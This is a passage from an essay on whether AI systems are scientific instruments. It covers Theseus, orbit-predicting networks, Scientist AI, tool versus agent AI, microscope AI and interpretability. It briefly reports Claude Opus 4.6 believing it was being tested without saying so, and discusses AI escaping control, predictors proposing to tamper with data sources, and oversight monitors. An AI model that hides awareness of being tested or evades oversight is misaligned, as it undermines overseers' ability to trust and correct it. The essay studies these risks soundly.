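4. It stops when it can't find a smaller graph that works. What remains is often simple enough for a physicist to read.

One problem was to produce two entangled photons, whose properties are linked, along with a signal that they exist. In Theseus's design, six other photons strike six detectors, and the six clicks are the signal. Photons come in pairs, so a real signal requires four pairs at once. But three pairs are enough to set off all six detectors, causing a false alarm with no photons left over. If each pair had a one in ten chance of appearing, three would appear together once in 1,000 attempts and four once in 10,000. False alarms would then be about ten times as common as real signals.

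Theseus got around this by providing two ways for the false alarm to happen and making them cancel. In quantum physics, the chance of an outcome depends on the sum of the amplitudes for all the ways it can happen, and amplitudes can be negative. Here each way uses three lines, and its amplitude is the product of their weights. If all the weights are 0.3 except for one that is −0.3, the total is

(0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.3 × (−0.3)) = 0.027 − 0.027 = 0

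so this kind of false alarm never happens.

Nobody had explored this idea before. Once the physicists saw it in the graph, they extended it from photons with three possible states to photons with any number, without further calculation. De Regt and Dieks's criterion requires this ability.

Theseus isn't a learned model, however, and uses no training data. Physicists can read its results because people chose a readable way to represent experiments. Its speed also helped, because it could prune its graphs repeatedly. An earlier search had used 150,000 hours of processor time to design one quantum logic gate, while Theseus found a simpler design in a second. *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022) presents an open-source framework that builds on the same kind of graph.

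Krenn has had less success understanding AI's designs for gravitational-wave detectors, which hundreds of researchers have spent decades improving. He and two other physicists used AI to find more than a dozen designs that should be more sensitive. They could confirm this by calculation, but after half a year of study they still didn't understand why the designs worked.

### A model that predicted orbits

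In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling objects. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that could make Kepler's kind of prediction had also found Newton's law:

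1. They simulated planets moving in 10 million solar systems.
2. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position.
3. They tested it on solar systems it hadn't seen. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored above 0.9999.
4. They gave it some examples of the force on a planet and trained it further to predict the force in other cases.
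5. They used another program to search for a formula that matched the predicted forces.

According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. Doubling the distance therefore divides the force by four. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none of them made physical sense. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance at all. Vafa and colleagues also tried a simple comparison model that received the true masses, relative positions and velocities. From its predictions, the search recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

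This is strong evidence that a model can predict orbits almost perfectly without having a general law it can apply to a new task. It is weaker evidence about what neural networks can learn, because it mainly concerns one kind of network with one way of representing positions. Vafa and colleagues also asked three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to predict forces from a few examples. Most results were poor, but the test covered only five solar systems, the instructions didn't mention forces, and all three models are now well out of date.

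Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the failure partly on the network's design. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 labels and had to learn which labels stood for neighbouring places. It learned this only roughly, which made distances hard to work out, and gravity depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and varied how many past positions the network received.

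With 100 past positions as input, the network's internal activity closely matched the dimensions of the ellipse. With only the last two, it closely matched the force. Two positions are enough for Newton's method. If an object moved from 10 to 12 in the last step, it would reach 14 in the next one with no force acting on it. If it reaches only 13.5, a force has held it back by 0.5. A network given just two positions can't fit an ellipse to them, but it can calculate the force.

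The network that saw 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, but it had less in common with Newton's theory.

Liu and colleagues' results don't fully answer the original study. They found the force inside the network, but didn't test whether the network would use it in a new task. They also knew what they were looking for, and chose two positions because Newton's law requires two. Krenn and colleagues had already warned that when a machine rediscovers a known law, it is hard to tell how much of it the researchers built in.

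### Control without understanding

The sociologist James Evans and Duede worry about what happens to science when prediction succeeds. In *After science*, they argue that people's ability to control nature is "beginning to outpace human understanding of nature". Curiosity used to lead people to seek understanding, which often brought control as well. If AI provides control directly, they think, people may lose some of the curiosity that leads to new questions and methods.

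People have learned to control natural processes before understanding them. Animal breeders used patterns of inheritance long before Gregor Mendel had a theory of them. But breeders' predictions often failed, which gave people a practical reason to want a theory. A biologist who can look up a good prediction of almost any protein's shape has less reason to study why proteins fold. The drawback of lacking a theory might become clear only later, when someone needed to predict the shape of a protein for which there were no data, such as one made from the amino acids in meteorites.

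Before Newton, astronomers could make Ptolemy's model of the planets more accurate by adding circles to it. Walker argues that scientists adopted Newton's model because it explained more, not because it predicted better. If so, people may keep looking for explanations even when they have accurate predictions.

A defender of the instrument view can also reply that telescopes don't provide explanations either. Galileo discovered four moons of Jupiter with a telescope, and Newton later explained their orbits. Walker groups AI with telescopes and microscopes as "technologies of perception", which collect information that a society then has to interpret. On this view, expecting an explanation from AlphaFold is a mistake.

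The reply works as a defence of calling AI an instrument, but it doesn't remove Evans and Duede's worry. A telescope provides observations that still need explaining, whereas a learned model provides predictions, which scientists used to get from theories. Galileo's discoveries gave astronomers more reason to want a new theory of the heavens, while AlphaFold's success may make a theory of protein folding seem less urgent.

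### Illusions of understanding

Scientists may also fail to notice what they don't understand. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn of a kind of science in which "we produce more but understand less". Nobody can know everything, so scientists rely on other people's expertise, and increasingly on AI as well. Messeri and Crockett think this can lead to three illusions:

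- *Explanatory depth.* Scientists believe they understand something more deeply than they do. A biologist who has studied a predicted structure might feel sure of how the protein works, for instance, but have no idea what a mutation would do.
- *Exploratory breadth.* Scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that AI tools can test. Laboratories that rely on AlphaFold might neglect proteins that switch folds, because it predicts them badly.
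- *Objectivity.* Scientists believe that an AI tool has no point of view, or represents all of them, when it reflects the views of its developers and the people behind its training data.

More accurate models wouldn't solve this problem, because the illusions come from trusting AI too much as well as from its errors. Messeri and Crockett think the danger may grow as AI becomes more humanlike. They don't object to all uses of AI in science, but they consider treating it as a collaborator riskier than treating it as a tool. This gives the instrument view some practical support. Even if the view describes the newest systems poorly, scientists who think of AI as an instrument may be less likely to mistake its knowledge for their own.

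Based on De Regt and Dieks's criterion, researchers could check their understanding by writing down roughly what they expect, and why, before running a model on a new case. If they can't, they probably understand less than they thought.

People can also learn by reading some of what AI produces. AlphaEvolve writes programs and AlphaProof writes proofs, and a reader may find a useful method in either, as physicists did in Theseus's graphs. Length can make this difficult, though. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, and reading it at one line per second without sleeping would take more than six months. A proof checker can confirm that the proof is correct, but that doesn't help anyone understand why the hypothesis is true. However, much of a formal proof is routine detail, so mathematicians may be able to extract the main ideas without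 reading every line.

Krenn and Champion propose building AI teachers to help with this. They point out that people learn from each other by talking, not by examining each other's brains. An AI teacher could draw diagrams, apply an idea to new examples and set exercises. The exercises may matter most, because a fluent explanation could easily make students think they understand an idea better than they do, and an unfamiliar problem would show whether they can use it without help.

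## Proposals to build AI that only predicts and explains

Most people who call AI an instrument mean it as a description, but that description fits the newest research agents poorly. Some researchers treat it as a design goal instead. They want to build powerful AI that answers questions or explains data but has no goals in the world, mainly because they think powerful agents are dangerous.

### Tool AI

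In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for this kind of AI. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* criticised the institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, for assuming that such an AI would be an agent. He pointed to Google Maps, which plans routes better than people do but doesn't drive the car. It scores many routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes that route can ask for another.

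On Karnofsky's account, tools and agents begin with the same calculation and differ in what they do with the result:

- An *agent* calculates which action would best achieve some aim, and then carries it out.
- A *tool* makes the same calculation, and then shows people the action, its likely consequences and the alternatives.

Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always choose the tool version, and that such a program would have no reason to mislead its users. He answered the objection that an AI must act to gather data by saying that a tool can work with the data it has and tell people what else would be worth collecting.

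In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the organisation, classed Karnofsky's tool as a planning oracle, where an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. A program that can find the best action for any aim already has most of what makes an agent effective, since someone only has to carry out the answer.

The idea still has prominent supporters. Manyika reports that Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely read AI textbook, argues for oracles or other designs without agency because of the risks.

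### Scientist AI

The most detailed proposal comes from Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call it Scientist AI, after an idealised scientist who only wants to understand the world. They argue that an AI must have intelligence, ways of affecting the world and goals before it can escape human control. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, have very few ways of affecting the world, and have no goals in it. Its two main parts are:

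- A *world model*, which generates theories of cause and effect to explain a set of observations, and gives each theory a probability. Short theories that fit the data well get the highest probabilities.
- An *inference machine*, which takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is right. It takes all the theories into account, in proportion to their probabilities.

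Suppose fish are dying in a lake. The world model starts with two theories that it considers equally likely: the fish lack oxygen, or factory waste is poisoning them. Then someone observes that most of them die just before dawn, when the oxygen in a lake is often lowest. If this observation has an 80% chance under the oxygen theory and a 20% chance under the poison theory, the probability of the oxygen theory rises to

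(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The lake's owner now asks whether an air pump would stop the deaths. If it has a 90% chance of working under the oxygen theory and a 10% chance under the poison theory, the inference machine should answer

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A system that simply adopted the likelier theory would say 90%, which is overconfident.

This calculation assumes that the observation is true. Scientist AI would treat "someone wrote that the fish die before dawn" as the observation, and separately estimate whether that is true, since the writer could be lying or mistaken. An ordinary language model learns to predict what people write, which is not always true.

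Real problems involve far too many theories to list, so neural networks would have to approximate both steps. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, even without new data, because the world model can generate practice examples for the inference machine. But they can't guarantee that the search will find the right theory. They compare it to looking for all the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter. If a virus is killing the fish and none of the world model's theories include one, the answer about the air pump could be badly wrong.

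Scientist AI would produce theories that people can read, unlike the oracle that Krenn and Champion imagine. Its individual answers might still be hard to follow, because they would come from a neural network. Bengio and colleagues want users to be able to ask for increasingly detailed explanations of any step.

### Keeping goals out

Several features of the design are meant to keep the system from developing goals by accident. It would start afresh with each question, so it couldn't carry a plan from one to the next. Its training would depend on a fixed set of data, and it would get no reward for anything that happened in the world. Bengio and colleagues also expect the preference for short theories to work against hidden agendas. Every extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its starting probability, so an agenda that took only 10 bits to describe would make a theory 1,024 times less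 likely at the start. They say this argument needs more research.

Predictions that affect their own outcomes are a harder problem. Suppose people ask the system how likely a bank is to fail this week. If the forecast is 90%, customers may withdraw their money and the bank will probably fail. If it is 2%, they may leave their money there and the bank will survive. Either forecast could turn out to be accurate, so choosing between them would determine what happened to the bank.

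Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for the probability in an imagined world where someone deletes the answer before anyone reads it. That question has one right answer, so the system has no choice to make. But the forecast might no longer be accurate once people read it.

Scientist AI is still a research plan, and the 2025 paper reports no experiments with a finished system. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, that year to develop it. The planned first step is to adapt an existing language model to check the actions of other AI systems. Narrow predictors such as AlphaFold already fit much of the design, since they answer one kind of question and have no goals in the world. It is much less certain that anyone can build a general scientific system the same way.

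### Choosing experiments

Scientists explain the data they have and also decide which data to collect. The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that choosing which data to collect gives agents a large advantage in learning as well as in acting.

Suppose a chemist wants to narrow an alloy's melting point, which is somewhere between 0 and 1,024 °C, to a one-degree range, and can only test whether the alloy melts at a given temperature. Choosing temperatures at random would take about 2,000 tests on average. The chemist would need only 10 tests if each one were halfway between the highest temperature at which the alloy stayed solid and the lowest at which it melted.

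Bengio and colleagues accept that choosing experiments well is valuable, but reply that a system can choose an experiment without carrying it out. Scientist AI would look for experiments that are likely to reduce the uncertainty about which theory is right. Scientists can measure this uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. In the lake example, the 80–20 split between the theories has 0.72 bits, and the owner could do one of two tests:

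| Test | Positive if the fish lack oxygen | Positive if there is poison | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for low oxygen at dawn | 95% | 5% | 0.49 bits |
| Check one water sample for poison | 5% | 50% | 0.16 bits |

The oxygen test is much more informative. In practice there would be too many possible experiments to compare one by one, so Bengio and colleagues would train another network to propose informative ones. People would run the experiments and add the results to the data.

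This is a good answer to the claim that science needs an AI that acts by itself. But the whole cycle is still an agent in the weak sense, as a materials search loop is. Bengio and colleagues recognise one resulting danger, that a system looking for information might propose tampering with its source. They would exclude such plans from the experiments the system considers.

Their answer also works less well for physical skills. Gwern gives the example of a robot arm learning to grip an object. Random movements would almost never produce a successful grip, so a fixed record of them would teach the robot very little. It has to try a movement, see what happens and try again. Bengio and colleagues allow for some narrow agents, which they consider less dangerous because such agents know about only one kind of task.

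### Why companies build agents anyway

Gwern's other argument is economic. People want results rather than advice about how to get them, and waiting for a person to approve every step is slow. If human review takes half the time needed to make a decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed.

People may also stop adding much to the results. In "advanced chess", where human players work with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch mistakes. According to Gwern, by about 2007 the humans' own errors increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

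Gwern adds that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can choose to only answer questions. This argument assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and it addresses ability rather than safety.

Gwern has turned out to be largely right that companies would build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems more like agents because users want it and it makes business sense. The research agents at OpenAI and Anthropic are clear examples.

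The pressure to remove people from research varies between sciences. If an experiment takes two weeks, an hour of human review adds only 0.3%. Review slows work much more in mathematics or programming, where an agent may be able to test an idea in seconds. A tool could therefore compete fairly well with agents in a biology laboratory even if it couldn't in software.

Karnofsky had already answered the objection that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He said that anyone reckless enough to do this would probably also ignore theories about how to make agents safe, so the remedy was to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Bengio and colleagues similarly think that technical solutions won't be enough without laws and international treaties. They also designed Scientist AI partly to check agents' actions if people build agents anyway.

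### Acting on a predictor's advice

A system without goals can still affect the world through people who follow its advice. Gwern points out that when many drivers follow Google Maps, they change the traffic it predicts and can make that traffic worse. Checking the advice is only a partial safeguard, because people tend to check less as they trust a system more. A summary of a plan may also leave out a drawback that would have mattered to the people reading it.

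*Tools want to become agents* describes a danger in asking an AI tool for plans. Suppose someone asks it for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the job than anyone else. The best plan may therefore be to put the AI in charge, and a person who followed that plan would turn the tool into an agent.

A user could also deliberately turn the predictor into an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe a program that repeatedly queries Scientist AI about what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer and feeds the result back. Together, the program and the predictor form an agent with goals, even though the predictor still has none of its own. Someone could also misuse the predictor without building an agent, for example by asking it how to make a biological weapon.

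Their remedy is to have another copy of Scientist AI estimate the probability that an answer would cause harm, and withhold the answer if that probability is too high. They would make the check stricter when the estimate is uncertain. For example, if people will accept a 1% risk, and the system estimates 0.5% but can't rule out 2%, it should withhold the answer.

This check depends on how well the system understands what people consider harmful, and someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. It also doesn't stop people who have their own copy of the system from removing the check. The proposal is therefore more likely to reduce the risk from agents than to eliminate it.

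### Microscope AI

Another proposal, called microscope AI, is to train a model to predict something but not let it act. Researchers then study the inside of the model to find out what it has learned, and use that knowledge themselves instead of asking the AI for advice. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described the idea in 2019 and credited it to Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. Scientists using microscope AI would be examining the model, while the "computational microscope" that Krenn and colleagues describe provides data about nature.

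Lisa Schut and colleagues, in a study published in 2025, tried something similar with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero does choose moves, so it isn't a pure predictor, but the researchers used it as a source of knowledge:

1. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from worse ones.
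2. They kept patterns that another neural network could learn from examples and that were unusual in human games.
3. They gave four leading grandmasters chess positions that illustrated these patterns, and asked them to find the best moves.
4. They showed the grandmasters AlphaZero's moves, then tested them on new positions.

All four grandmasters did better on the new positions. This is encouraging evidence that people can learn something new from inside a model, but the sample was very small, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The grandmasters also learned from examples, not from a theory stated in words, which may be enough to win at chess, but a biologist would usually want to know why a pattern holds.

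Liu and colleagues found the force of gravity inside a network that predicted orbits, but they already knew Newton's law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes that the patterns AI finds in DNA and protein data are often hard to understand and provide no biological insight. Microscope AI would have to make such patterns understandable without anyone knowing in advance what they were.

### How much of a network people can read

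Interpretability is the study of how neural networks work inside. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and working out how the parts interact. In December 2026 the team announced a change of priorities. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team now focuses more on safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

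One of the more promising methods translates a network's activity into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two language models. One describes a set of internal numbers in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train the pair to reconstruct the numbers as accurately as possible, so the description has to contain useful information.

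The method revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

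Other researchers think a full explanation is still worth pursuing. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the field is making progress towards simple, accurate explanations of parts of a network, and that these make it much easier to tell what a model is really doing.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata is more optimistic still. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and studies neurons, the small units of calculation that make up a network. An early study found a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Such cases convinced many researchers that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neurons, and that people would have to separate those ideas before they could understand anything.

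Cammarata now thinks he and others misread this evidence. In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, about 90% of the neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative outputs, counted separately) had one main job. Another 7% had two related jobs, and researchers didn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He warns that the new figures depend on what counts as a single job.

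Some independent evidence supports this view. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that individual neurons in open-weight models generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually worse than programs trained for the purpose. But *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether Goodfire's methods would work on models whose designs are secret.

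Cammarata and Lindsey could both be right, because knowing what most neurons do is different from knowing how they work together. Someone could correctly label every part of a clock and still not know why it keeps time. Scientists who want a theory from microscope AI need to know how the neurons work together, but a few well-understood parts could be enough to suggest a hypothesis they can test in the laboratory.

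## What the instrument view implies for scientists, credit and responsibility

Scientist AI and microscope AI would keep people at the centre of research by design. Kohli expects people to stay there anyway, even as AI begins to do science, because "the telescope didn't make astronomers obsolete".

### Astronomers and computers

Kohli's argument needs a premise that the essay leaves out:

1. Premise: the telescope didn't make astronomers obsolete.
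2. Premise: AI is an instrument like the telescope.
3. Unstated premise: AI leaves interpretation to people, as the telescope did.
4. Conclusion: AI will not replace scientists.

The unstated premise explains why the telescope was good for astronomers. The more observations a telescope produces, the more work there is for people who can make sense of them. By the end of the 19th century, astronomers were attaching cameras to their telescopes, and photographs piled up at the Harvard Observatory, which hired women known as computers to process them. *The Last Astronomers* (Sokol, 2026) reports that the observatory's collection holds some 600,000 glass plates.

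Before digital machines, a computer was a person who did calculations. Kohli mentions these human computers when he compares a scientist's first experience of AI with the moment rocket scientists got digital machines. The rocket scientists gained a great deal, but the machines took over the human computers' work, and the occupation disappeared. The history of the telescope can't show whether today's scientists are more like the rocket scientists or the human computers.

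Some of the computers' work required judgement, which weakens a reply Kohli could make, that they did arithmetic while the scientists did the thinking. On a 1934 photograph of the Coma Cluster, the Harvard computer Muriel Mussells Seyfert marked 431 galaxies near the centre, and she had to judge which smudges were galaxies. She also helped to calculate the cluster's mass. The result supported the new idea that the cluster contained unseen "dark matter", but she received no credit for it.

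AI now also does some of the interpretation. Alyssa Goodman's group at the Center for Astrophysics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had tried for years to separate the motion of a galaxy's spiral arms from other patterns in the data. ChatGPT solved the problem in a few minutes. But when her colleague Cecilia Garraffo asked ChatGPT and Claude for an exact description of a rotating black hole in an alternative theory of gravity, both failed, and Claude wrote an impressive-looking paper that only restated existing ideas. Garraffo tried this before AI systems produced the major proofs of autumn 2026, so these failures are weak evidence of what they can do now.

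Nobody has replaced Goodman. She chose the problem, and her group planned to write several papers on the results. But the unstated premise was false for part of her work. Kohli nearly concedes this when he predicts that scientists will move "from interpreting what AI finds to understanding why it matters".

Kohli also argues that people do science for meaning as well as answers. David Hogg, an astrophysicist at New York University, takes a similar view. After a visiting speaker told graduate students there that AI had made them unnecessary, Hogg wrote a paper arguing that training students is one of the purposes of astrophysics, and that people in the field want to do astrophysics, not just learn the answers. Garraffo disagrees. She thinks that if AI can reach the truth faster, it would be "very narcissistic" to hold AI back so that people can feel they are discovering things.

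Hogg gives people a good reason to keep doing science, but not necessarily a reason for anyone to pay them for it. Paid work for human scientists may be safer in astronomy than in most fields, because the public likes having people study the stars and few lives depend on quick answers. A patient waiting for a drug, by contrast, is unlikely to care whether a person discovered it.

### Asking questions and checking answers

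Kohli expects scientists to become "architects of questions", but they may spend even more of their time checking answers. If a scientist spends 80 hours developing a hypothesis and 20 hours testing it, and AI cuts the development time to one hour, a project takes 21 hours instead of 100. The scientist can then finish nearly five times as many projects, but testing takes up 95% of their time, up from 20%.

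Natasha Latysheva, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts that scientists will start the day by reviewing what their AI agents did overnight. Her colleague Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead work on Co-Scientist, warns that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate an entire output. Finding such a claim may take an expert. Even in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof, their colleague Thang Luong expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

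Ethan Vishniac, editor-in-chief of the American Astronomical Society's journals, told Sokol that submissions have surged since language models became popular, which makes reviewers harder to find. Submissions from established astronomers have mostly levelled off, but those from outside the known community are still rising. Vishniac fears that journals will have to resort to "pretty much arbitrary gatekeeping". Such gatekeeping would hurt outsiders with good work, who are among the people AI could help most.

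People have mostly learned to check research by doing it. Rafael Martínez-Galarza, an astronomer in Garraffo's group, says he is in a "sweet spot" because he learned to code and supervise students before AI arrived, so he can use it without trusting it blindly. A student who starts with AI may never acquire those skills. The cosmologist Minas Karamanis argues that the hours students spend confused are what later enable them to do original work. Google DeepMind suggests that science students may need to train for periods without agents, much as mathematics students still prove theorems unaided.

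### Who can answer for a result

Scientists often depend on colleagues' work that they can't check themselves. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) argues that this is acceptable only because scientists can trust one another, which means more than relying on one another. A climber who relies on a rope is disappointed if it breaks, but a scientist who fakes data betrays colleagues' trust and would have to answer for it.

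Ordinary instruments fit this picture because their makers understand them and can answer for them. An astronomer who doesn't know how a spectrograph works can trust the engineers who built it. Koskinen argues that nobody can play that role for an opaque neural network, because even its developers can't fully explain how it reaches its results, so no one can take full, informed responsibility for them. Scientists then depend on the network as blindly as they sometimes depend on a colleague, but they have nobody to hold to account.

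Like Duede, Koskinen exempts cases where scientists establish the result by other means.

Koskinen considers several ways out and rejects each of them:

- *Reliability.* Koskinen thinks that Durán's computational reliabilism describes current practice well, but that it doesn't identify anyone who is accountable.
- *Monitoring.* Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard hold that a person and an instrument can form a single agent, provided the person can notice when something goes wrong. Koskinen replies that a scientist would notice if a program labelled a seagull as a toaster, but might miss a less obvious mistake.
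- *Extended minds.* Andy Clark argues that monitoring isn't necessary, since people don't monitor their own memories either. Koskinen answers that scientists don't accept memory as proof. Historians, for instance, don't take recollections as evidence without question.

Koskinen could accept the Synthese paper's counterexample, AlphaFold 2, and still ask who answers for a wrong structure.

A more direct reply is that people can be responsible for using something that nobody fully understands. Scientists don't know exactly how general anaesthetics make people unconscious, but an anaesthetist is responsible for choosing the dose and watching the patient. Similarly, a scientist can be responsible for testing a model, using it only on suitable cases and reporting its errors. This seems right but incomplete. An image classifier, unlike an anaesthetic, may contain decisions about which kinds of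 mistake are acceptable, and Koskinen also wants someone to be responsible for those decisions.

### When scientists keep control

Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, treats control over a method as a matter of degree. The account adapts an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons, and has two conditions:

- *Tracking.* The method responds to standards that scientists in the field accept, and they can establish that it does.
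- *Tracing.* At least one scientist can explain, by those standards, how the method produced its result.

The polymerase chain reaction, which copies a stretch of DNA many times, meets both conditions. Biologists have benchmarks for each step, and someone in the laboratory can explain how the final result came about. A neural network fails the tracking condition if it identifies cancer from a stray mark on a scan, because the mark has no medical meaning, and the scientists may not know that it is failing.

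How much control scientists have also depends on what they want to do. Biologists who want to explain a cancer need to know how its genes and proteins interact, and Ratti argues that they can't extract this from a model with a very large number of features. But if they only want to sort tumours into types, they can compare the model's groups with clinical and laboratory measurements. Scientists can therefore have reasonable control over an opaque model when they use it to classify tumours, but lack that control when they use the same model to explain a cancer.

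People also make choices that shape a model before anyone uses it. One is how to balance precision, the share of flagged cases that really are tumours, against recall, the share of tumours that the model flags. Developers can combine the two in a single score, where P is precision, R is recall and β sets how much recall matters:

F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

Suppose they have to choose between two models:

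| | Precision | Recall | Score if β = 0.5 | Score if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Model B | 60% | 90% | 0.64 | 0.82 |

A hospital that mainly wants to avoid missing tumours would set β above 1 and choose model B. A laboratory picking tumours for an expensive study might set β below 1 and choose model A. Neither has to look inside the models, and in both cases a person can answer for the choice.

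This removes part of Koskinen's difficulty, because people do make some of the decisions about acceptable mistakes. It doesn't help with decisions that arise during training without anyone knowing. For example, if most of the tumours model B misses are of one rare kind, scientists can't tell that from its score. Ratti accepts that scientists' control can only be partial.

### Authors and inventors

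Journals deny AI systems authorship for much the same reason that Koskinen denies them trust. In January 2023, Nature and Science announced that they would not accept an AI system as an author. Nature's editors explained that authors are accountable for their work, and that AI tools can't be. They also asked researchers to disclose their use of such tools.

Disclosure of AI use can decide whether a journal publishes a paper. Sokol describes a 20-year-old in Chennai, India, who claimed to have built a system that conceived, carried out and wrote up a study of a distant radio source. An American Astronomical Society journal accepted the paper in March 2026. According to the young man's blog post, the journal later rejected it because he had not disclosed the nature of his AI use. By that account, the journal objected to the missing disclosure rather than to a machine having done the research.

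The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has gone further and explicitly adopted the instrument view. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) tells examiners that AI systems "are instruments used by human inventors". It calls them "analogous to laboratory equipment", as well as to software and research databases. Only a person can be an inventor under US law, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2022.

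The comparison with laboratory equipment is odd, because the office accepts in the same paragraph that AI systems may "generate ideas", which a centrifuge doesn't do. To show that an inventor may use ideas from elsewhere, the office cites court decisions about help from other people. One, from 1853, held that Samuel Morse was the inventor of his telegraph even though he had taken advice from men "skilled in the science". In its legal argument, the office therefore treats AI more like a knowledgeable adviser than a piece of equipment, except that a human adviser who contributed enough could become a joint inventor.

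To count as an inventor, a person must have conceived the invention, which means having a definite idea of the complete, working invention and "not just a general goal or research plan". Suppose a chemist asks an agent for a better battery electrolyte, and it returns a new compound with instructions for making it. The chemist began with only a goal, but might claim to have formed the complete idea on reading and understanding the answer. The guidance doesn't clearly settle whether that is enough. If it isn't, the compound may have no inventor, and so no one could patent it.

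Examiners may seldom face this question, because the office normally presumes that the people named in an application are the real inventors. The new guidance replaced a version from February 2024, which asked whether a person working with AI had contributed significantly to the invention. Rich and Borella (2025) point out that both versions rest on the same court decisions. The law hasn't changed, but the office is now telling examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents.

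### Who gains from each description

Calling AI a tool mainly benefits the people and companies that use it, because they keep the patents and the authorship. It also benefits the AI's developer, since responsibility for a mistake tends to fall on the user. Calling AI a discoverer mainly benefits the developer, because it makes the product look more impressive. Sokol observes that AI companies seem to value astrophysics problems as good publicity. A developer could have reason to call its AI a discoverer in an announcement and a tool in a patent application.

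Readers who see AI described as the discoverer may overlook the scientists who chose the problem and confirmed the result, as Anthropic's scientists did for the enzyme system that Claude found. If AI is described as a tool, they may overlook everyone whose work went into it. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went partly to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold, which learned from structures that biologists had spent decades determining. Seyfert's case is a warning about treating work as mere computation. Her contribution was easy to overlook when the credit went elsewhere, and the same could happen to a person doing similar work alongside an AI system today.

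### What gets studied

Tools can also influence which questions scientists ask. Ratti argues that molecular biologists have traditionally wanted to explain mechanisms, but that machine learning pushes them towards prediction and classification, which it does better. This shift can happen without anyone deciding that explanation matters less, because scientists find it easier to make progress on the other goals.

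The largest study of this kind of effect is by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, the 310,957 papers (0.75%) that used AI. On a sample, its classifications agreed well with those of human experts.

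Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year, received 4.84 times more citations and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier than those who didn't. Successful scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, but the advantage in papers and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers. That makes it more likely that AI helped, though the comparison can't rule out differences in ambition or resources.

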